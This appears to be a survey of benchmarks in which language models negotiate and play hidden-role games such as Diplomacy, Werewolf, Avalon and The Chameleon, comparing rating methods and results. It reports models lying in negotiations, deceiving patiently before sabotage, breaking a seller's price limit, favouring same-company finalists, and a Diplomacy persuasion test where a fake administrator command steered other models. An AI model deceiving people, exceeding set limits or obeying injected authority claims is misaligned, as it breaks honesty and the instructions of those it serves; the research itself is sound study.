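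Frequent bluffing didn't guarantee success. Gemini 3 Flash offered only zero-value cards in 8.8% of its challenges, compared with 25.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 27.0% for TrackerAgent. The weaker models lost mostly because they managed their money badly. Several bid more than they had, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite challenged an opponent for a goose despite having no money cards left. In one auction, DeepSeek v3.2 raised its bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody bid against it. It may have mistaken its own last bid for a rival's, though Müller and Müller can't rule out that it was raising deliberately.

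All seven models ran at a low reasoning setting, so these results are weak evidence of how stronger models would play. The programs also received exact data, while the models had to keep track of the game from written descriptions.

### Deals that fail after signing

In the benchmarks so far, a deal has its full value as soon as the parties agree. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates what happens afterwards. Six fictional countries negotiate tariffs and shares of one another's imports over five years. Software turns each agreement into specific terms, rejects any that are impossible, and then calculates how much trade takes place.

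Suppose a country can export 100 units of cobalt and signs agreements to supply two others with 80 units each. If the two agreements have equal priority, each customer receives 50. The exporter has a perfect deal rate, but each customer is 30 units short. An agreement can also harm a country that had no part in it. If an importer promises one supplier 30% of its market, the other suppliers must divide the remaining 70%.

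Kong and colleagues score each country on its economic health, which combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and success in meeting trade targets. They compared five types of agent over 100 games:

| Agent | Proposals accepted | Economic health score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Simple rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model | 75% | 57.1 |
| Language model with a memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
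| TACTIC, the researchers' own agent | 85% | 68.8 |

TACTIC uses the same language model as the other two, but it also keeps a profile of each counterpart, plans its offers and reviews what its past agreements delivered. Kong and colleagues conclude that the rate of agreement is a poor guide to the value of the agreements. Their results support this only in part. Both measures rank the five agents in the same order, but differences in the rate of agreement are a misleading guide to differences in value. The plain language model got its proposals accepted more than twice as often as the simple rule-based agent and scored about 10 points higher. TACTIC scored 12 points higher than the plain model with only a modest increase in agreements.

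The language-model agents all used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The same researchers designed the benchmark and its winning agent, TACTIC, and they acknowledge that the environment may favour TACTIC's methods. Weighting growth, inflation and the other components differently could also change the ranking.

### Diplomacy without special training

Cicero needed a language model trained on Diplomacy and a separate planner. The harness that Duffy and colleagues built in 2025 lets general-purpose models play without either by describing the board to them in text. For each unit, the description lists neighbouring territories, nearby enemies and the closest supply centres the player could capture. Each model also keeps a private diary and rates every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. If a model gives an invalid order, the harness prompts it again and, if the errors continue,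 orders the unit to hold.

Duffy and colleagues compared models by having each play France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The score is the number of years France survives plus the number of centres it holds, and a win before 1925 adds a point for each year remaining until then. Larger models generally scored higher, with o3 and Kimi-K2 at the top. Between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid.

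o3 stayed on good terms with the other powers even as its army grew, while Kimi-K2 was less popular. When the researchers repeated the games without any negotiation, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. With negotiation, the difference was only 0.65 and could easily have been chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's friendships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. Kimi-K2 might instead have gained from talking, and with 20 games per model, the change in the gap could itself be partly luck.

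They also studied persuasion by replaying one moment of a game in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy. Turkey had one round of talks to change their minds, using a method the researchers chose. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals to fairness or empathy. A message posing as an administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument and shifted attitudes more than twice as far. However, Mistral-Small played all the powers Turkey had to persuade, and other models may be harder to fool. The researchers recorded how the powers labelled Turkey, but a power that calls Turkey neutral may still attack it.

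The wording of the instructions strongly affected play. Small models often ordered their units to hold, which wastes a turn. With prompts that strongly encouraged attacks, Mistral-Small's rate of holding fell from 58.9% to 24.1%, and Devstral-Small's wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine. Two studies with different prompts could therefore report very different results for the same model in the same game. To limit this problem, Duffy and colleagues used simple instructions for their main comparison.

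### Judging promises and lies

Duffy and colleagues also studied how reliably four models kept their diplomatic commitments. They found that models had characteristic habits against similar opponents, but some changed their approach sharply when they faced stronger ones.

To check a promise, a researcher has to find it in the conversation, work out which orders would keep it, and compare these with the orders the player gave. The comparison is easy because the game engine stores every order, but the other two steps require judgment. Suppose England tells France, "I'll stay out of the Channel as long as you don't build a fleet in Brest." If France builds the fleet and England enters the Channel, England hasn't broken its promise. A judge that read only England's message and its next order would wrongly conclude that it had. The program that Wongkamjan and colleagues used on Cicero's games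 was often wrong too.

A language model judge can read the whole conversation and might handle such conditions better, but it can also misread them, and its mistakes may favour some models over others. For example, it might treat polished messages as more trustworthy than blunt ones. Zhu and colleagues hid the players' names when they had language models judge lying, but this wouldn't prevent the problem because the style remains visible. They also compared the judges' decisions with those of people and a panel of other models, but acknowledge that some bias may remain.

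Their judges found lie rates in ordinary play of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok-4. The type of negotiation mattered as much as the model. o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% in the cases with several issues and 46.8% in price negotiations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over price encourages bluffing because most arguments concern things the other side can't check, such as costs or rival quotes.

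Lies are harder to judge when a model has to invent details that its instructions leave out. If a model playing a contractor says that its best carpenter is busy until May, a judge could call this a lie or a reasonable part of the role. A high lie rate in such cases could therefore reflect how freely a model improvises as well as how readily it deceives.

### The effect of the other players

A round robin measures strength relative to the models that take part. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4.1 broke its own limit as a seller in 2.3% of negotiations where no good deal was possible, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 1.9%. Against o3 alone, the rates were 11.5% and 9.5%. Each tournament figure is an average over five opponents, so essentially all of these breaches must have occurred against o3, and both rates would have been close to zero without it.

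Shares of the surplus depend in the same way on the opponents a model faces. As a seller, o3 would average 78% of the surplus if half its buyers were copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash and half were copies of itself, but about 68% if all were copies of itself. A model can therefore fall in the ratings because stronger opponents have joined, even if it has not become worse at negotiating.

Fixed opponents make results easier to compare over time. Duffy and colleagues use Devstral-Small, Müller and Müller use their three programs, and TERMS-Bench uses a scripted counterpart. But a model can score well by exploiting one opponent's habits. In Cattle Trade, most models won more often against groups with two copies of EconomyAgent, the most cautious program, and least often against groups with two copies of TrackerAgent. Only Gemini 3 Flash won most of its games against the TrackerAgent groups.

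## Hidden-role games between language models

Unlike agents in a negotiation, who each have their own price or payoff, players in a hidden-role game win or lose as a team. A werewolf who argues badly may therefore still win because it has a clever partner. Researchers who rank language models by these games must work out how much of each result to credit to each player.

### The first environments

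In Hoodwinked, a text game that O'Gara published in 2023, players search a house for the key to escape while one of them tries to kill the rest. After each murder, the survivors discuss it and vote to banish someone. AvalonBench, published the same year by Light, Cai and colleagues, tested language models in single games of Avalon against opponents that followed fixed rules.

In Werewolf Arena, which Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen published in 2024, players bid for the next turn to speak, so a werewolf could stay quiet during an argument or bid high to answer an accusation. The models in these studies are long out of date, and later tournaments have involved far more games.

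### Game Arena's Werewolf tournament

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 31,472 games of the eight-player Werewolf described earlier, with eight models that were current in February 2026. They first adjusted the rules, because the village won too often in pilot games. They compared four sets of rules by having Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats in 500 games under each set.

The village won 73.4% of games under the standard rules and 72.4% when the doctor could no longer protect himself. The rate fell to 60.6% when tied votes no longer eliminated anyone and players spoke and voted in a fixed order. In the final version, where the order rotated and the doctor couldn't protect the same player two nights in a row, the village won 56.7% of games, though chance could explain this last drop. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to doctors who protected anyone who claimed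 to be the seer every night, but most of the improvement came before the rule against repeated protection.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview later won the tournament. Rules balanced around its style of play might give it a slight advantage, although the changes were meant to help werewolves and not any particular model.

Before writing each player's prompt, the harness filters the event log to include only what that player may see. In the earlier example, only Clara receives the entry showing that Bruno is a werewolf, and both werewolves receive Ada's vote to kill Felix.

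The prompt tells each model to put its team's victory ahead of its own survival. Without this instruction, a villager might reasonably keep quiet to avoid being killed next. The prompt also includes the model's own earlier private reasoning, which can help a werewolf keep its story consistent. If the text becomes too long for a model, the harness removes the oldest quarter and tries again, so the model may no longer see what players said on the first day.

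### Separating skill from roles

A model's raw win rate partly reflects the roles it happened to draw. If the village wins 56.7% of games, a model that is a werewolf less often than its rivals will win more without playing any better. This luck evens out over tens of thousands of games, but a raw win rate still gives the roles unequal weight. Half of the seats in each game belong to ordinary villagers and only one in eight to the seer. Two invented models show how much this can hide:

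| Role | Share of seats | Model X's win rate | Model Y's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 1/4 | 44% | 48% |
| Seer | 1/8 | 58% | 50% |
| Doctor | 1/8 | 57% | 57% |
| Villager | 1/2 | 57% | 57% |
| All seats | | 53.9% | 53.9% |

The two models have the same overall win rate, although Y is a better werewolf and a much worse seer.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a game-theoretic rating, which treats the ranking as a game with three imaginary players. Two players each choose a model and want it to have the higher win rate in a given role. The third chooses the role and gains from a large difference between the win rates, whichever model is ahead. If the models are X and Y, the third player would prefer the seer role, where they differ by 8 points, to the villager role, where they don't differ.

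An equilibrium of this game assigns a probability to each combination of role and rival model. A model's rating is its average lead over rivals drawn with those probabilities. Suppose the rival is always X, and the role is seer 60% of the time, werewolf 30%, and doctor or villager 10%. If Y trails X by 8 percentage points as seer, leads by 4 as werewolf, and ties in the other roles, its rating is 0.6 × (−8) + 0.3 × 4 = −4.8 + 1.2 = −3.6 percentage points. X's rating is 0 because its rival is itself. In real ratings, the best model is similarly close to zero and the others are below it.

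The game has many equilibria, and the researchers choose the one that spreads probability most evenly over models and roles, because otherwise the ranking might depend on a single role and on luck in that role's results. They also reduce the influence of roles in which the win rates are too uncertain to separate the models.

As a check, they calculated Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Elo gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference, d, between two players' numbers. The stronger player's expected score is

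1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In Werewolf, the researchers counted a win for one model over another whenever the first was on the winning team and the second on the losing team. Elo ranked the eight models in the same order as the game-theoretic rating did, so separating the roles changed no model's position, but it showed in which roles each model gained or lost.

The Elo ratings also show how much less a difference in skill affects results in a team game. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led GPT-5 mini, the lowest-ranked model, by 151 points. On the standard Elo scale, it should win about 70% of the games in which they are on opposite teams. In chess on the same platform, it led by 800 points, which predicts a score of 99%.

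### The ranking, and how it changed in poker

The same researchers also had models play chess and two-player poker, so their Werewolf results can be compared with results from two games without conversation. Poker scores are given in big blinds won per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

| Model | Werewolf rating (percentage points) | Poker score | Chess Elo |
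|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10 | −15.2 | 1325 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36 | 5.5 | 1297 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 | 46.6 | 933 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 | 17.6 | 236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | 12.8 | 189 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23 | −19.2 | 632 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28 | 27.1 | 773 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 | −94.9 | 525 |

In Werewolf, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 performed too similarly to rank with confidence, as did the two Grok models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe both Gemini models as strong in every role, while GPT-5 mini did badly in all of them.

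The teams of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did worse when these models played the seer. The researchers suggest that the models had trouble sharing what they knew without drawing suspicion, as Clara did when the village exiled her. But a seer can also fail by investigating the wrong players or by revealing itself so early that the werewolves kill it, and the rating doesn't distinguish between these mistakes.

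Each of the eight models played 180,000 hands of poker. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping cards the second time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best Werewolf player, lost money. It was too cautious, folding 43.8% of the time when it had posted the big blind and its opponent raised. GPT-5.2, the best poker player, folded only 7.6% of the time in that position. Grok 4 was seventh of the eight in Werewolf but second in poker.

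The models' Werewolf ranking is closer to their chess ranking (rank correlation about 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings) than to their poker ranking (about 0.21). This is surprising because poker, like Werewolf, involves hidden information, while chess has none. Eight models are too few to establish a pattern, but the results don't support the idea that one general skill at handling hidden information decides both Werewolf and poker. Poker players have to estimate probabilities and size their bets, while werewolves have to persuade other players who can answer back.

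### MindGames and its ratings

MindGames was a competition at NeurIPS 2025, an AI research conference. Teams could train a small model for the games or add their own software to a large one, so the competition ranked complete agents rather than models alone. According to *MINDGAMES*, 76 teams entered 944 agents across four games. One of the games was Secret Mafia, which has two mafiosi, a doctor, a detective and two ordinary villagers. Agents played 5,332 games of it on an open ladder and 882 in the final.

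The organisers rated agents with TrueSkill, which stores an estimate of each agent's skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. Every agent starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.3. Ratings change more when a result is unexpected or when σ is still high.

If one new agent beats another under TrueSkill's usual settings, the winner's rating rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and the uncertainty about each drops to 7.2. If the new agent instead loses to an established one with a rating of 35 and an uncertainty of 1, its rating falls by about 2 points, but the established agent's rises by only 0.03. In a team game, TrueSkill adds up the members' skills to predict the result and then adjusts every member's rating, so a player who contributed nothing to a win still gains from it.

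Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents. On the open ladder, agents could inflate their ratings by repeatedly beating weak agents that the organisers kept online. For the final, the organisers reset the ratings, mostly matched the teams' agents with one another, and ran separate divisions for small open models and for agents of any size. The best small agent won 73.1% of its games and had a rating of 27.2, while the best agent in the unrestricted division won 82.7% and had a rating of 13.9. These numbers can't be compared across divisions because the two pools contained different agents.

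### Winning through other players' invalid moves

TrueSkill accounts for who won but not why, and mistakes in following the rules decided many Secret Mafia games. In the final, 444 of the 882 games contained at least one invalid move, such as a vote in the wrong format or an attempt to protect a dead player. The environment silently corrected errors by the doctor and the detective, but it eliminated any player that made two invalid votes in a row.

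Formatting errors can decide a game before any deception takes place. Suppose the mafia kills a villager on the first night, leaving two mafiosi and three other players. During the next day's vote, one of those three twice names a player in the wrong format, and the environment removes the voter. The mafiosi now make up half of the survivors, so they win. In the final, Secret Mafia games that ended through such errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game.

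The five highest-ranked agents in the small-model division had the following records:

| Team | TrueSkill | Games | Win rate | Games with its own error | Games with another player's error | Games another player forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 27.2 | 130 | 73.1% | 4 | 129 | 61 |
| Tungsten | 23.8 | 132 | 64.4% | 10 | 131 | 63 |
| Odyssean | 18.4 | 106 | 46.2% | 0 | 105 | 46 |
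| Phoebus | 12.5 | 122 | 48.4% | 11 | 121 | 58 |
| Order of the Phoenix | 6.1 | 132 | 13.6% | 111 | 92 | 53 |

RLGaming won about 95 of its 130 games. If it won all 61 games in which another player forfeited, it won only about 34 of the other 69, or 49%. Its lead could therefore come largely from not forfeiting when other players did.

That calculation assumes the most extreme case. A forfeit doesn't always help the remaining players, because the player who drops out may be a teammate. Order of the Phoenix won only about 18 games, although another player forfeited in 53. Its own errors, in 111 games, probably explain much of its low rank. Better deception or deduction may also have contributed to the top agents' ranks. Ranking the agents again on error-free games alone would test this, but each of these five played only one such game.

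*MINDGAMES* proposes that other benchmarks treat a high rank as evidence of reliability, not strategic skill, if more than about 30% of games contain errors and games that end early typically last less than half the expected length. By contrast, the top three small agents in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, caused no forfeits in 446 games, so their ranking is easier to interpret.

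Luck in role assignment was also a bigger problem than in Game Arena. In RLGaming's tests, a basic version of its agent for the unrestricted division won only 16% of its games on the village side. Adding structured notes, estimates of each player's role and lessons from past games raised this to 60%. Every version won between 88% and 96% of its games as a mafioso.

If six players voted at random, with no doctor or detective among them, the village would win about 13% of games. The basic agent did little better than that as a villager, so its high win rate as a mafioso may reflect weak villagers more than skilful lying. Several teams also reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright when playing as mafia.

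### A fixed set of opponents

The organisers' remedy is MG-Ref, a frozen set of agents from the final that anyone can use to test a new agent. For Secret Mafia, it contains the four highest-ranked small agents, which forfeited between 0% and 9% of their games. It leaves out Order of the Phoenix, which forfeited 33%. A new agent therefore has fewer chances to win through opponents breaking the rules.

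The new agent plays 96 games, with its seat and the mix of opponents changing on a fixed schedule. Each game has six seats, so the new agent faces five opponents, and one of the four available opponents appears twice. Only the new agent's rating changes, which lets researchers compare agents tested months apart. The report on each agent also gives the number of games with errors by that agent, games with errors by other players, and forfeits.

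MG-Ref makes results more comparable, but it covers a narrow range of play. The organisers estimated that the final needed more than 15 active agents for stable ratings, and MG-Ref has five, including the new agent. A win rate near 50% over 96 games has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The reference agents use small models from 2025, so a much stronger model might beat them easily. An agent could also do well by learning how these particular agents play.

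### Players who remember earlier games

Most tournaments erase the players' memories after each game, so lying in one game doesn't hurt a player's reputation in the next. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play repeated games of Avalon with some memory of earlier games. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote comments on themselves and the other players. In later games, they could read their last three self-assessments and their accumulated comments on the others.

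In the longest run, five agents named Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve played 50 games and referred to past behavior 105 times in their discussions. By game 20, Alice and Diana had been described positively most often, with words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable", and Bob and Eve least often. Over the remaining games, Alice and Diana together received 150 places on approved mission teams, 46% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve received. The difference fell to 38% when Ellawela excluded cases in which leaders chose themselves.

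All five players were copies of the same model, so these reputations can't reflect lasting differences in character or ability. Alice may have drawn good roles more often. The agents also wrote their descriptions after learning the roles, which makes some of the patterns unsurprising. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil, but this doesn't show that they could have told his role during play.

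Some agents recognised that a good reputation is poor evidence when roles change every game. In game 35, Bob warned against relying on past games because a trusted player might be evil this time. Eve likewise suggested trying a new pair instead of the usual one.

Ellawela also compared games with and without memory, using groups of five to ten players. The evil team won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without it. Memory may help the good team, but a difference of this size could be due to chance. In the five-player games, the good team won 40% of the time in both conditions, well below the two thirds that Carminati and colleagues calculated for optimal play with private communication.

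A smaller experiment varied how long the model reasoned before acting. Evil players sometimes let an early mission succeed to gain trust, then sabotaged a later one. They did so in 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 with low effort. The result suggests that models deceive more patiently when they reason more, but 12 games are too few to measure the effect precisely.

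### A contest without teams

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) avoids the problem of shared credit by having each player compete for itself. Seven language models play a game based on the television show *Survivor*, with no secret roles. In each of five rounds, they hold private conversations, make speeches and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two finalists, so a player who betrays others to survive may lose their votes.

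Murphy rates the players with a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each one a skill. A player's chance of winning is its skill divided by the total skill of everyone in the game. In 999 games among 49 models, GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex with 2.86. Against six players with a skill of 1, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64/11.64, or about 48%, of its games, compared with one in seven for an average player.

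Murphy argues that such a benchmark resists two problems with fixed question sets, saturation (near-perfect scores) and contamination (leaked questions). A new model can always beat the current leader, and there is no fixed answer to memorise because opponents adapt.

Neither protection is complete. Murphy acknowledges that scores could stop rising if new models stop getting better at the game. The game logs are public, so later models might train on them and learn what persuades particular opponents, even though they can't memorise an answer.

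In final votes between models from different companies, players were also 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for the finalist from their own company. The effect was clearest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. The game hides the models' names, so voters may have responded to a familiar style or shared ideas about what makes a good winner. A model's chance of winning therefore depends partly on how many other models from its company are playing, which the Plackett–Luce model ignores.

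### How much a win reveals about one player

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that measuring individual play instead of team results was uninformative in Werewolf. Their measure of how precisely players identified others' roles was about 0.65 for every model, and their score for successful voting was close to its maximum for all of them. Players have usually agreed on a target by the time they vote, so a vote shows little about what each one worked out alone. A player who knows the truth may also vote with the group to avoid revealing its role. Survival is also a poor measure, because a seer who reveals a werewolf and dies for it may have made the best possible move.

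It is more useful to compare teams that differ in only one player, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did using win rates from the recorded games. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved the team's results in every role. The effect of adding Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on the role and the model it replaced.

This kind of comparison needs many games because one player usually has little effect on the result. If replacing a villager changes the village's chance of winning by 3 percentage points, researchers need about 2,200 games with each player before the difference is twice its standard error. Small tournaments can also produce contradictory rankings, in which one model beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found an average of two such cycles in random samples of 1,000 games, but almost none in samples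 as large as their full tournament.

Over enough games, a win rate can show that a player helps its team against a particular set of opponents, but not how it helps. A werewolf may win because it lied well, because its partner lied well, or because a villager sent two invalid votes. To tell these causes apart, researchers must compare what each player said with what it knew, as some studies of Among Us do.

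## Controlled experiments on one skill at a time

Controlled experiments are another way to find out why an agent won or lost, because they remove other possible causes before the game begins. The researchers choose the secret, give every agent the same task, and in some studies also fix the counterpart's strategy.

### A counterpart made of formulas

In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues have each agent bargain with a program that has a hidden price limit, urgency and stance. Formulas turn these traits into three kinds of behavior:

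1. Accepting: the program never accepts an offer beyond its own limit. Within the limit, it is more likely to accept a better offer, and more likely to accept any offer if it is urgent or the deadline is close.
2. Walking out: after a few rounds it may leave, but only if the agent's current offer is beyond its limit.
3. Making counter-offers: it moves part of the remaining distance towards its limit, plus or minus some random noise. It moves further if it is urgent or conciliatory and less far if it is aggressive.

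Suppose the program plays a seller with a limit of 60 who has just asked for 100. If it moves 20% of the remaining distance each round, it will next ask for 92 and then about 86, ignoring the noise. A language model then puts each decision into words, which may sound warm or threatening, but the tone never changes the price because the program has already set it.

Because the evaluator knows every probability, it can calculate an optimal strategy by working backwards from the last round. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 100 has one offer left. If the seller has a 50% chance of accepting 70 and a 90% chance of accepting 80, the two offers are worth 15 and 18 on average, so the buyer should offer 80. Reaching the last round is therefore worth 18, and the evaluator uses that figure to compare the buyer's options in the previous round.

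Zhang and colleagues put 13 language models and three simple programs through the same 1,800 negotiations. No deal was possible in a third of them. The table shows some of the results for the other 1,200:

| Agent | Share of surplus | Deal rate | Share of surplus when a deal was reached | Error in judging the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 69.9% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 72.1% | 0.218 |
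| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 60.6% | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 52.3% | 0.247 |
| Program that concedes 30% of the distance to its limit with each offer | 38.7% | 99.9% | 38.7% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 36.3% | 0.251 |

Deal rates no longer distinguish between strong models. Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of possible deals. Doubao closed the most but got 17 percentage points less of the surplus than Claude Opus 4.6. When no deal was possible, only one model made an agreement, and it did so once in 600 negotiations.

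Understanding the counterpart didn't guarantee a good price either. Grok 4.20 estimated the program's hidden traits most accurately but came ninth in share of surplus. The leading models' estimates also didn't improve as the conversation went on. However, the models reported these estimates when asked, and may not base their offers on them.

### Why an agent falls short

Zhang and colleagues use the reruns described earlier to split the difference in performance between an agent and the calculated best strategy into three parts. The inference gap is the agent's gain from having the correct probabilities, the uncertainty gap is its further gain from knowing the counterpart's traits, and the control gap is the rest.

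| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | about −31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | about 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini's problem is clearly control. It did slightly worse with the correct probabilities, and still bargained badly when it knew the seller's exact limit.

The uncertainty gap is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 gained so much from knowing the counterpart's traits that it outscored the strategy Zhang and colleagues define as optimal, which made its control gap negative. That strategy is optimal across the range of counterparts an agent might meet, so an agent that knows exactly which one it faces can do better. A large uncertainty gap doesn't prove that the agent made mistakes, because no bargainer could have learned all the traits from the conversation.

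The researchers also used the fixed counterpart to test how agents respond to tone. They compared counterparts whose language reflected their true stance with similar ones whose language revealed little. All 13 models got a smaller share of the surplus when the language was informative, even though the extra information should have helped. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much and that pressure made their play erratic.

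This effect shrank for all eleven models that Zhang and colleagues retested with price histories for real Amazon products. A known market price may have given the agents a more reliable guide than the seller's tone. The models' ranking stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

### Comparing models with an equilibrium

Liang and Xu also calculated a theoretical benchmark, but both of their negotiators were language models. Only the buyer had information about demand for the product, and the two had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The prompts included the probability of each level of demand and instructions for calculating profits, but no guidance on which contract to offer or what to infer from a rejection. The researchers compared 9,840 negotiations with an equilibrium in which both parties bargain rationally and update their beliefs correctly.

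The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, and their contracts captured 95.4% of the maximum surplus before subtracting losses from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. If each extra round reduced a deal's value by 10%, a deal in the third round would keep 81% of its value. In Liang and Xu's settings, between 21% and 34% of the maximum surplus was lost to delay, depending on how patient the parties were supposed to be.

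How serious this is depends on whether delay does much harm in practice. Software agents can exchange three offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu describe the penalty for delay as a stress test, not an estimate of what time is worth. The strongest models took longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds compared with 2.75) but found better contracts, capturing 98.9% of the maximum surplus before the delay penalty, compared with 91.0%.

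An equilibrium strategy is the best choice only if the other party also follows the equilibrium. If a language model opens with a poor offer, the buyer may be right to reject it and wait. The extra rounds show that the pair bargained more slowly than two rational parties would, but not which party was responsible.

Contracts that lose money are easier to judge, because the models had the profit formulas and accepting a loss was a mistake whatever the other side did. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

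Liang and Xu also changed one condition at a time. When GPT-5-mini could exchange only numbers, not messages, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. The same restriction shifted the surplus towards sellers for Google's middle and strongest models.

Instructions about patience had the largest effect on how the surplus was divided, accounting for 90% of the variation that the researchers could attribute to their experimental conditions. That percentage depends partly on how widely they varied patience, but it shows that a company's instructions to its agent can greatly affect the outcome. Among the models' own characteristics, the developer best predicted the split. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer received on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models.

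### Keeping secrets and extracting them

A bargainer has to learn the other side's limit, hide its own and choose good offers. *AIDG* (Sakhawat, Sadab and Shahriar, 2026) separates the first two skills by giving one model, the Holder, a secret that another, the Seeker, tries to obtain. Six models played 439 games, and Holders won 86.6% of them. The researchers conclude that models are much better at keeping a secret while continuing to converse (containment) than at extracting one.

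In 289 of the games, the players talked freely about a secret such as "The alarm code ends with 42". The Holder could be vague or change the subject but wasn't allowed to lie. Another language model decided whether the Holder had given the secret away. Seekers won 21.9% of the games in which they had prior knowledge of the secret and 3.5% of those in which they didn't.

The prompt gave Seekers with prior knowledge the secret word for word and told them to make the Holder confirm it. The 21.9% therefore measures how often these Seekers got the Holder to admit a secret they already knew. Only the 3.5%, or five games out of 143, measures how often Seekers extracted a secret they didn't know. Their task was very hard, because they had no idea whether the secret concerned an alarm code, a broken chair or a glass of water.

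The other 150 games were a version of Twenty Questions. The secret was one of 100 everyday objects, and the Holder could answer only "yes", "no" or "maybe". The Seeker had 15 turns to ask about the object's properties and could make one final guess. Asking a direct question such as "Is it a chair?" disqualified the Seeker.

| Result | Share of games | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker disqualified | 41.3% | 62 |
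| Seeker chose to guess and was wrong | 23.3% | 35 |
| Seeker had to guess at the end and was wrong | 20.7% | 31 |
| Seeker guessed correctly | 14.7% | 22 |

Holders won 85.3% of these games, but this is poor evidence of skill at containment. They had to answer truthfully with one of three words, which left them almost no way to protect their secret, and they won 62 games only because the Seeker broke a rule.

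Excluding games that ended in disqualification, Seekers won 22 of 88, or 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash won 32% of its 25 games as Seeker and Llama 4 Maverick won 4%, but Llama was disqualified in 18. In the games they finished, Gemini won 8 of 23 and Llama won 1 of 7, but these are too few games to show a difference in reasoning. Disqualified Seekers may also have been close to the answer. Most models that broke the rule did so around the tenth or eleventh turn on average, and some may have known the object and asked about it in the wrong form.

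The remaining failures aren't necessarily signs of bad questioning either. The prompt told the Seeker only that the secret was a concrete, physical object, which leaves thousands of possibilities. If it had listed the 100 objects used in the game, seven yes/no questions would have been enough to identify the secret, well within the 15 turns allowed.

Sakhawat and colleagues also gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. In the free conversations, models rated about 350 points higher as Holders than as Seekers. Under the Elo formula, a Seeker rated 350 points below its opponent should win about 12% of the time, and Seekers actually won 12.8%. The rating gap therefore only restates the win rate. It can't show whether models are poor Seekers or the rules make seeking hard. Easier secrets or longer games would narrow the gap even if the models stayed the same.

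The revised version of *AIDG* (2026) no longer presents the gap as surprising. It attributes the gap to the difference between the tasks, because a Holder can deal with each question separately, while a Seeker has to plan a series of them. It puts more emphasis on the finding that models' ratings varied much more as Seekers (a standard deviation of 53.3 points) than as Holders (1.9). But these figures average the two versions of the game, in which the Holder rankings were exact opposites, and this may have hidden some differences between Holders.

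A model that is good at persuading may not be good at resisting persuasion. In *AREG*, Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim tested both skills in a negotiation over money and found a correlation of only 0.33 between them across models. Asking for verification was a particularly good defence.

### Telling a friend without telling an enemy

A Holder can keep its secret by being vague, but sometimes an agent must also show its allies that it knows something. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026) studied this problem in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* using the party game The Chameleon. In their experiments, four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret, and the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each player says one word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. If the vote is correct, the chameleon gets one guess at the secret. The informed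 players win only if they catch the chameleon and it guesses wrong.

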